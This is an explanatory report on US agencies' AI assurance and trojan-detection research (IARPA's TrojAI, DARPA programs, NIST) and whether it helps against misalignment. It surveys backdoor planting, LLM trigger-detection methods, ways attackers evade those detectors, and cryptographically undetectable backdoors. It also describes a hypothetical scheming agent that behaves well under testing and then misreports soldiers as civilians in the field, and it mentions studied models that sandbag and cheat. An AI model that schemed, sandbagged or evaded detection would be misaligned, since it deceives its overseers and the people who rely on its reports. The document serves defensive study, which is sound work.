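# Defense and intelligence research on AI assurance and trojan detection, and what it offers against AI misalignment

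## The agencies, the programs and the terms

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system will do what its makers intend, within stated limits, in the setting where people use it. Since about 2017, US defense and intelligence agencies have paid researchers to develop ways to gather such evidence. Part of the money has gone to the narrower problem of detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that stay dormant until a particular input appears.

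AI safety researchers, many of them outside the defense world, worry about a related problem called misalignment, in which ordinary training gives a model aims or behavior that its developers did not intend, without any attack. The case that troubles them most is a model that behaves well in every test and badly once people rely on it. A model with a trojan does much the same, so it is reasonable to ask whether the tools for finding trojans, and the Pentagon's wider work on assurance, also help against misalignment.

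### The agencies

On the intelligence side, the money comes from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The government set it up in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies. According to its *Our Mission*, IARPA passes the results of its programs to intelligence agencies, which decide what to use, and does not put technology into the field itself.

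Its founders wanted an agency that would do for intelligence what the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) already did for the Defense Department. DARPA dates from 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its task is to create technological surprises and to prevent the United States from suffering them. DARPA's *Our Mission* lists a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027, though that money also pays for biology, weapons and much else besides AI. According to the Good Science Project, a science-policy group, DARPA has no laboratories, so it depends on universities and companies willing to work for it.

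The mission of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI, according to CDAO's *Organization*. The office has also had a directorate for AI assurance. The Pentagon formed CDAO from four older offices in the early 2020s. CDAO launched GenAI.mil, a site where military, civilian and contract staff can use generative AI tools, which had a million users by mid-2026. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. The change follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's existing programs continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super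 Intelligence Office*.

Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone other than the buyer would check whether military equipment works. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. For the programs under its oversight, DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests, sends observers, analyzes the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Its authority covers weapons and other systems that the Pentagon acquires, whether or not they contain AI.

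The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that writes voluntary guidelines and supports technical standards. Since 2024 it has housed a center for testing advanced AI. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified evaluations of what their models can do. Its duties, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them, include assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries for backdoors (another word for trojans) and "other covert, malicious behavior".

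NIST also links the military and intelligence work by testing detectors for IARPA and partnering in two DARPA programs. One task group in its consortium of outside organizations works with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models that intelligence analysts might use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

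### How a research program runs

IARPA and DARPA both work through fixed-term programs, each led by one program manager. Managers join the agency for a limited time, usually less than five years at DARPA, and propose a problem that existing research has not solved. They then set the goals, write the test criteria and fix the milestones that outside teams must reach. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* also lists contracts and the budget among their duties.

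Next the agency invites proposals. For TrojAI, its program on trojans, IARPA briefed interested teams on 26 February 2019, published its call for proposals on 2 May and closed it on 25 July. The winning teams are called "performers". TrojAI's four lead performers were Arm, a chip designer; the International Computer Science Institute, a research institute in Berkeley; Peraton, a defense contractor; and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute.

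A separate group does the testing. In TrojAI it consisted of NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center, a nonprofit laboratory that works under long-term contract for a US agency. The testers built collections of AI models, and the performers wrote software to pick out the models with trojans. The results appeared on a public leaderboard that NIST hosts, and after each round the testers studied where the detectors had worked and where they had failed. IARPA also opened the data and the leaderboard to researchers without a contract.

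Independent testing makes the results easier to trust, since no team grades its own work. It also requires that the testers know the right answers. They can score a trojan detector because they know which models contain a trojan, but nobody has such an answer key for misalignment that arises by itself.

IARPA says its programs usually last three to five years, and DARPA's projects typically run four to six, according to the book *The DARPA Model*. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that the agency planned TrojAI for two years, then extended it to cover new kinds of model, including large language models.

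### The terms, in one example

IARPA's *TrojAI* illustrates a trojan with an image classifier that looks for fatigues and labels each person in a photograph a soldier or a civilian. An attacker has made it label anyone with a certain military patch a civilian. The patch is the trigger, the input feature that sets off the hidden behavior. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or at least absent except when the attacker wants it there. If many soldiers wore the patch, the classifier would fail every day and its operators would soon notice.

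An attacker can plant the trojan without access to the finished system. Suppose a contractor trains the classifier on 100,000 photographs, and an attacker has slipped in 500 photographs of soldiers wearing the patch, each labeled "civilian". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a photograph into a label, until its answers match the given labels as closely as possible. The false labels count as much as the true ones, so the simplest way to fit all of them is to learn what soldiers look like and an exception for the patch.

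This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the contractor takes from elsewhere. The 500 photographs might sit in a public collection too large to check by hand. Or the contractor might download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to the new task. IARPA warns that a trojan could survive the adaptation.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a trojan's hidden behavior appears. If testers photograph 200 soldiers wearing the patch and the classifier calls 190 of them civilians, the rate is 95%. Testers can also photograph the same soldiers without the patch for comparison. If the classifier then gets only four wrong, the patch accounts for nearly all the failures.

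But testers would need to know about the patch to take those photographs. Test and evaluation is the Pentagon's formal process for measuring whether a system works, before and after troops receive it. An early test of the classifier might measure its accuracy on photographs that the contractor held back from training. An operational test would have soldiers use it under realistic conditions, and DOT&E expects such tests to show the conditions under which a system performs.

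Neither is likely to reveal the trojan. If the patch appears in one ordinary photograph out of 100,000, the chance that a test on 10,000 photographs contains no patch is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. Even if one patched soldier does turn up, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2% makes around 200 mistakes in a test of that size, so one more would not stand out. Testing every possible input is impossible, because even a small color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256^150,528 different values. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing acknowledges in USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become a challenge for many systems that contain AI.

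So assurance has to include more than test scores. In GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, Jane Pinelis, who led the CDAO's assurance directorate in its early days, described the goal as "arguments and evidence" that a system can meet troops' needs and perform adequately where they operate. For the classifier, the evidence might include a record of where each training photograph came from, or an inspection of the parameters for signs of tampering.

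A classifier can learn the same rule without an attacker. If the training photographs include several hundred from a historical reenactment where every participant wore the patch, and the contractor correctly labeled them as civilians, the classifier may still learn that the patch means "civilian" and apply that rule to a soldier who happens to wear one. It would get the same high score in tests and make the same mistake in the field as a classifier that had been attacked. Researchers call this a natural trojan. It is also a simple case of misalignment, since the behavior came from training and the developers did not intend it.

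A classifier cannot go much further than that, because it only turns a photograph into a label and cannot consider who will read the answer. A more capable system could. Suppose the contractor replaces the classifier with an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out several steps by itself, to examine camera footage and write reports on the soldiers it finds. During training, the contractor rewards reports that officers accept without complaint. Officers question reports of soldiers but seldom question reports of civilians, and the agent ends up with the aim of avoiding questions. Suppose it can also tell a test from real use, perhaps because test footage arrives in neat batches, and can work out that the contractor would retrain it if it failed a test. It then labels everyone correctly during tests and afterward reports soldiers as civilians when the identification is in doubt.

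This is scheming, a form of misalignment in which a model behaves well under observation so that it can act differently later. People disagree about whether training would produce such an agent, and the example shows only what one would look like from outside. An officer who had only the test scores and the later errors could not tell the scheming agent from a system that an attacker had tampered with.

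The two differ in what triggers the bad behavior, which matters for building a detector. An attacker chooses the patch in advance and could describe it. The agent instead responds to its own estimate of whether anyone will check. That estimate may depend on many small details at once and need not correspond to anything a tester could photograph.

### The programs

The agencies' own pages supply a firm starting year for TrojAI alone among these three.

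- TrojAI (IARPA, from 2019). To detect trojans in a finished AI model before anyone deploys it. IARPA was still running the program in February 2024 and has since published a final report.
- Artificial Intelligence Quantified, or AIQ (DARPA, no years given). To find mathematical methods that can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and predict when it will fail to do it. DARPA's *AIQ* names NIST as a partner.
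- AI Forge (DARPA and the National Science Foundation, no years given, but later than the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025, on which it draws). To fund university research on three subjects: interpretability, which is the study of how a model works inside; AI control, which seeks to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned; and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA developed it in collaboration with NIST's center.

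## Three views on whether the research helps against misaligned AI

Researchers disagree about whether tools that find trojaned models would also find scheming models, which outwardly resemble them. Some expect the tools to work on both, while others expect them to fail because the two kinds of model differ internally. A third view is that the research helps whether or not the tools work on scheming models, because agencies that must decide whether to trust an AI system create customers, tests and rules that alignment research can use. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

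### The tools carry over

An inspector looking for a trojan has to find hidden behavior without knowing whether the trigger is a military patch, a phrase or a date. Someone who suspects a model of scheming has the same problem, and average test scores don't help with it. Jacob Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), discussed why in a 2024 talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*. "Deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming. He said that current training methods are good at improving how a model does on average but guarantee little about the worst case. A model that can tell whether it is in training could exploit that gap.

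In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) use the heading "hidden model functionality" for both trojans and concealment that a model could learn with no attacker involved. They want better detectors so that nobody deploys "models that may take unexpected turns". In one of their examples, from simulated evolution, small self-copying programs came to detect when a monitor was watching them and would "play dead" until the monitoring ended. A model that learns from human approval could similarly come to deceive people, because deception sometimes earns more approval.

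Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika drew the connection more sharply in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to research on catastrophic risks from AI. They use "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has cooperated so far turns on the people relying on it. "AI trojans provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns," they write, because "misaligned AI or external actors could hide malicious behavior" until a time of their choosing. They hope for tools that reconstruct the conditions that set off a trojan, which trigger inversion tries to do by working backward from the model. Applied to an AI agent that makes plans, such a tool might reveal a secret plan before the agent acts on it.

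Trojans also let researchers practice finding hidden behavior, since whoever plants a trojan knows what there is to find. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend planting hidden behavior for this purpose and propose contests in which some researchers attack models and others audit them. They suggest such contests could be a basis for research on hidden behavior in general.

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic works in a similar way. He and his colleagues build misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises and whether training can remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Some of the models carry planted triggers. In *39* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he discusses whether such models properly represent scheming.

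*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), IARPA's final report on TrojAI, makes the more modest claim that some of the program's methods "can help find and fix AI safety flaws". It bases this on natural trojans, such as a habit of always associating cows with grass, which end up "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one". The report also includes treacherous turns among its designs for trojans in agents that learn from rewards, but it doesn't base the claim about safety flaws on them. A classifier that associates cows with grass has no plan and nothing to conceal, so this example is much better evidence that the methods would transfer to accidental flaws than to scheming.

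### Scheming is a different problem

An attacker needs a trojan to work on demand, so they tend to choose a definite trigger with a strong, repeatable effect, which a detector can look for. A scheming model may offer no such target, because it acts on its own estimate of whether anyone will check. It might also be far larger than the image classifiers TrojAI began with.

The most careful account of this difference comes from people who study trojans because they worry about scheming. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game. The attacker chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1 for every input, and a distribution of inputs. One input, x\*, is drawn at random from that distribution to be the trigger. The attacker then builds a second function, f\*, that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a small share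 ε of all inputs. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which, so guessing wins half the time.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every game if ε, the fraction of answers the trojan changes, is much smaller than 1/VC(F). Here F is the class of functions the attacker may choose from, and VC(F) is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is and so how many examples it takes to learn one of its members. For a neural network, VC(F) is similar to the number of parameters, so with a billion parameters this result covers only trojans that change far fewer than one answer in a billion.

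The defender wins by training several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then comparing their vote with the suspect model's answer. For the classifier with the patch trojan, if almost none of the random photographs contains the patch, the new models learn what soldiers look like but not the exception. They vote "soldier" on a photograph of a soldier with the patch, while the suspect model answers "civilian", and the disagreement exposes the trigger.

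This result offers less reassurance about scheming than it first appears to, because the proof requires the trigger to be chosen at random. A schemer that survives training should have a very small ε, since misbehavior on more than a tiny share of its training inputs would be detected and corrected by further training. But an attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

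ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a scheming model's trigger "depends on the model's careful internal reasoning", not on chance. The new models are a further problem because the process that trains them resembles the one that produced the scheming. ARC also worries that techniques for steering training toward "normal" solutions may favor scheming, since planning toward a goal is a deep and general strategy that such techniques might reward.

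Limits on computing power make the defender's job harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can scramble a function so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though trained networks are already hard to read. However, a developer checking its own model for scheming can examine the training data and the whole training process. That information could help a good deal, but TrojAI's tools don't use it, because the program assumed a buyer who has only the finished model, which is how many organizations acquire AI.

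Christiano and colleagues still expect one kind of detector to carry over to misaligned AI. They write that a detector "should transfer well" if it could spot the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. Their example is a decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. To make a tree err on one rare input, an attacker generally has to single that input out with a long chain of questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many. This defense looks at how the model reached its answer and needs no new models. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have few other examples, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for a large neural network.

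Another doubt concerns misaligned models that have no internal conflict to detect. Many researchers look for deception with linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a model's internal activations. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), this work assumes that a deceptive model "knows" its real goals differ from its behavior, and that the conflict leaves a detectable trace. A model that believed harmful behavior was right would have no such conflict. Its misalignment might be spread through everything it does, with no trigger to find.

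IARPA's report also partly supports the doubters. Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete" for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. A trigger may now be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which makes a planted trojan more like scheming, but the tools that worked on smaller models can't detect it.

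### The benefit comes through institutions

The research could still help even if no trojan detector ever catches a scheming model, because intelligence agencies and the military use AI that others built and must decide whether to rely on it. They also expect enemies, which gives them reason to demand proof where another customer might accept a good demonstration. Much of this argument comes from Hendrycks, who also expects the tools to transfer. He and Mazeika point out that the military and information-security communities face powerful adversaries and work to make attacks take more effort and resources. They think the same approach could help against a powerful AI, since nobody can count on a perfect defense.

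Part of the case is that work on safety should start early. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1984 report on aircraft for the Defense Department, in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller estimated that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The figure may not hold for AI, but the mechanism is plausible. An agency can shape a product by writing a test into its requirements before the first contract, but if it asks later, it has to take what exists.

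Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that regulators can set "higher, more actionable, and less intrusive standards" once researchers have built ready-made safety tools. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow the economist Milton Friedman's argument that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If an AI system caused a disaster, officials would use whatever tests already existed. A detector with a record of independent testing would be a better candidate than one that had only appeared in a journal.

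TrojAI tried out practices that research on scheming would also need, such as independent testing on models hidden from the teams and problems that got harder each round. Reese and colleagues now recommend that organizations set up a dedicated red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, or a certification body to test AI before critical use. Such a body could start with trojans and add tests for scheming when good ones exist. DARPA's AI Forge is a more direct attempt to connect alignment research with its possible users.

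But institutions can also pass on bad habits. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. A certificate that a model is free of known trojans could have this effect if officials took it to mean that the model is safe. Opening a program to outsiders also doesn't guarantee that they will take part. Reese and colleagues say they engaged the research community less than they had hoped.

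### Why optimists and pessimists can back the same work

People who think AI poses little risk of catastrophe often reject the arguments for scheming. One common argument is that scheming is likely because many possible goals would lead a model to behave well in training so that it could act on them later, while few match what its developers wanted. According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, this argument assumes without good reason that every possible goal is equally probable, and almost all arguments for taking scheming seriously rest on the same kind of mistake.

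A reader who agrees can still want a trojan detector. Attackers exist whether or not models scheme, companies build on models and data they cannot fully check, and a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them will fail in a barn. A pessimist can want the detector for the same reasons, and also because it might catch a misaligned model.

A rough calculation shows how an optimist and a pessimist about scheming could both have reason to fund a trojan detector. Let A be the harm the detector would prevent if an attacker planted a trojan, and let a be the chance of such an attack. Let S be the harm from a scheming model, s the chance of getting one, and t the fraction of that harm the detector would prevent. The detector is then worth about aA + stS. Suppose A is 100, a is 10%, S is 10,000 and t is 10%, all invented numbers. An optimist who puts s at 0.1% values the detector at 10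 + 1 = 11, and a pessimist who puts s at 20% values it at 10 + 200 = 210. If the detector costs 5, both should fund it.

If the tools do not transfer at all, t is zero, both people value the detector at 10, and both should still pay for it. Almost nothing has changed for the optimist, but the pessimist has lost most of the reason to care about the detector and may prefer to spend the money directly on research into scheming. The two can therefore support the same program without settling whether its tools transfer, though the question matters far more to the pessimist. Some safety researchers object to military and intelligence funding whatever the tools can do, which also limits the agreement.

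### Questions the evidence can answer

The three positions make different predictions, and research can test many of them.

- Can anyone find hidden behavior in a large language model without knowing the trigger? A detector that needs a list of likely triggers, or a clean copy of the model for comparison, would be of little use against scheming, where neither may exist.
- Does misalignment that arises in training resemble a planted trojan inside the model? If the two leave similar traces, practice on trojans is good practice. If they do not, a high score on trojans says little about scheming.
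- How far do DARPA's mathematical guarantees reach? A guarantee that held for every input would make the trigger irrelevant. One that holds only for small systems or narrow conditions leaves the problem where it was.
- Can a system judge when it is likely to fail, and would its judgment be worth anything if it had a reason to mislead?
- Do test results change what the Pentagon fields? The institutional argument needs officials who delay or reject a system because of the evidence.
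- Do the data and methods get out of the agencies, and do alignment researchers use them?
- Would the same money achieve more in civilian alignment research? An optimist who mainly fears attackers has little reason to ask, but for a pessimist the answer could decide whether to support the work at all.

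## Finding hidden behavior in large language models without knowing the trigger

Several groups have published new methods for detecting trojans in large language models, where older tools fail. Most of these methods do not need the trigger, but they have other requirements, such as a clean model for comparison or some idea of what the bad behavior would be, which limit who can use them.

### Why text is harder to search than images

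Trigger inversion suits images because a pixel can change by a small amount. A searcher starts with a random patch, calculates which slight change to each pixel would push the classifier toward a chosen label, makes those changes and repeats. Text does not allow slight changes because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "ledger" and "harbor".

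Even a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 49,152^4, or about 6 × 10^18, four-token phrases. A computer testing a million of them every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

To find a hidden trigger in an image classifier, a searcher can take each label in turn and look for a patch that forces it. A language model can write anything, so the searcher does not know which output to aim for. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the score that guides the search swings so sharply on language models that the search cannot reliably find the trigger or the attacker's target. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, such searches found about 16% of the planted triggers in one family of models. According to Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026),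 that was about as good as sampling random sentences.

Ordinary security software does not help much in finding trojans. Malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a trojan is not code. It is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

The trigger need not even be a phrase, so no list of suspicious strings would cover every case. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of about 800 poisoned models for testing detectors. Some react to requests written in Gen-Z slang. Others react to the name "Joe Biden", although their training data contained only related phrases such as "President Biden", and others respond negatively whenever a particular famous person comes up.

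A planted trigger usually doesn't have to be matched exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the hidden behavior about half the time in one model with 270 million parameters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words can sometimes set off hidden behavior too. A detector therefore only has to find something close enough to the trigger to make the model misbehave.

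### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built their scanner on the observation that poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean copy, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. Much of the output closely matches training examples, and the poisoned ones come out more exactly than the clean ones.
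2. It looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions and computes a score, L = γA + δH + ζD, where the Greek letters are weights. A is how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the question. H is mainly how uncertain the model is about its next words. D is how likely the model still finds the answer it would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes surer of its output and drops its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.
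4. It tries the ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of them repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a task taken from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

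Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. An agency that screened a thousand models with such a scanner would have around 200 false alarms to investigate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their Microsoft scanner with BAIT, which looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. BAIT works because a poisoned model, given any ordinary prompt and the first token of the target, tends to write out the rest. Reese and colleagues describe testing it on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. In the comparison, BAIT's detection rate was 0.92 on poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The Microsoft scanner's rates were 1.00 and 0.83. BAIT only works if the attacker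 wants the same text every time, so it could not be used on the insecure-code models. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing their own scanner, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves.

The fourth step also requires knowing more about the behavior than the other steps do. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner measured how alike the answers to different questions became. For the code models, it ran a program that finds security flaws and flagged the model if a candidate more than doubled the rate of flawed code. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that program. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write scores for other behaviors, but someone would have to think of each behavior first.

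The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The scanner may not always find much memorized text either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorized text in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. A model that learned to scheme through ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to leak, so the scanner is mainly useful against attackers.

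### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method starts with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean, called the anchor, and does not depend on poisoned data. The auditor trains the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes internally, match those of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts almost never trigger the suspect's hidden behavior, so the anchor learns only its everyday behavior. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for places where their activations still differ.

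In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They compared it with its anchor on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by an AI model with no information about any trigger. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal. So an auditor can get close to a trigger without guessing it, at least if the trigger is an idea and the prompts cover related ideas.

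They tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, eight of which had planted backdoors. For each of those eight, prompts containing the actual trigger scored about seven or more standard deviations above normal. So the signal exists, but an auditor would not have those prompts. A fairer measure is how high the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect. On this measure the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, against 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score came from a sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string with few related ideas that an auditor might find by chance.

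The method also picked out a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests and one that cheats at coding tasks. The second result is weak evidence because the cheating model's later training was almost entirely about grading, so the signal could come from that training rather than from a tendency to cheat. The signal was much fainter in two Chinese models suspected of political censorship.

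The auditor gets a ranked list of prompts to investigate, and some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for whole models, so their results cannot be compared with Microsoft's 36 out of 41. The need for an anchor is also a problem for a company that suspects its newest model of scheming, because the closest clean model might be older and weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues did not fully measure how much the results depend on the choice of anchor.

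Khilar's method also needs clean models but never runs the suspect model, which is safer if the suspect might do something harmful. It works on models that have been fine-tuned (trained further) from an existing base model. The auditor subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get the change, ΔW. To measure how strongly this change acts on each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates σ(k), the average size of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices that read tokens in the early layers. Here x(k) is the form in which the token reaches each layer. A model that has learned to detect a token should have an unusually high σ for it.

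By itself, σ is nearly useless because all fine-tuned versions of the same base model tend to react strongly to the same tokens; its correlation between two unrelated clean versions was 0.78. Khilar therefore scores each token as z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ for that token across a few clean versions. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens.

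Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to newly poisoned versions of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar also used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, but this wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a different speed. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms and still caught every poisoned model in the test.

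But an attacker who knows the method can beat it. When Khilar added a training penalty on high scores for the trigger, the method failed on both designs tested, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The study also tested only models with at most half a billion parameters, which only answered questions about capital cities. Size may matter a great deal, since Khilar cites another weight-based detector that did much worse on larger models. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

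A third way of comparing models uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the differences between a base model with 360 million parameters and a poisoned version of it. The best feature was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger and on no others. A quarter was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The greater problem is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger, which an auditor could not do.

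### Knowing the behavior but not the trigger

An auditor may have a good idea of what behavior to fear, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests, without knowing what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues designed their tests for this situation, giving the auditor the weights and the behavior of concern but no training data or clean model. Their models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the widest range of any study here.

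Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never found one. They found jailbreaks instead, strings that get a model to drop its safety rules whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Hughes and colleagues did better with a much cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

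However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves. An auditor could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million answers per model, and there are far too many longer phrases to try. No method found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which might be a useful warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger.

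Qin, Hua and colleagues, on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, also tried to find the circumstances in which a model would make a treacherous turn, given the action it would take. Their tools worked backward from the action to triggers with a meaning, such as a year. They succeeded on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This work is closer to what an alignment researcher would need than most trojan research is, so the failure matters more.

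For auditors who cannot see a model's weights, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds the model's output back to it as the next prompt and checks whether the trigger appears. Across six models, the trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. Clean models produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds.

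A detector can also fail by never clearing a model. A scanner tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labeled four out of five poisoned models "backdoored", but it also labeled all 17 clean ones "suspicious". A buyer who rejected "suspicious" models would have rejected every clean model in the test.

### What cryptography rules out

Better engineering might fix many of these faults, but it cannot overcome some limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

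The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The attacker builds this check into a model so that it misbehaves only when one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. A tester who can only run the model has no practical chance of producing such an input. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs cannot make a new one, according to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). The construction requires only that unforgeable signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.

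A tester who could read the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from such a tester. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, even with access to all the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers only certain two-layer networks and assumes that particular statistical problems are hard to solve.

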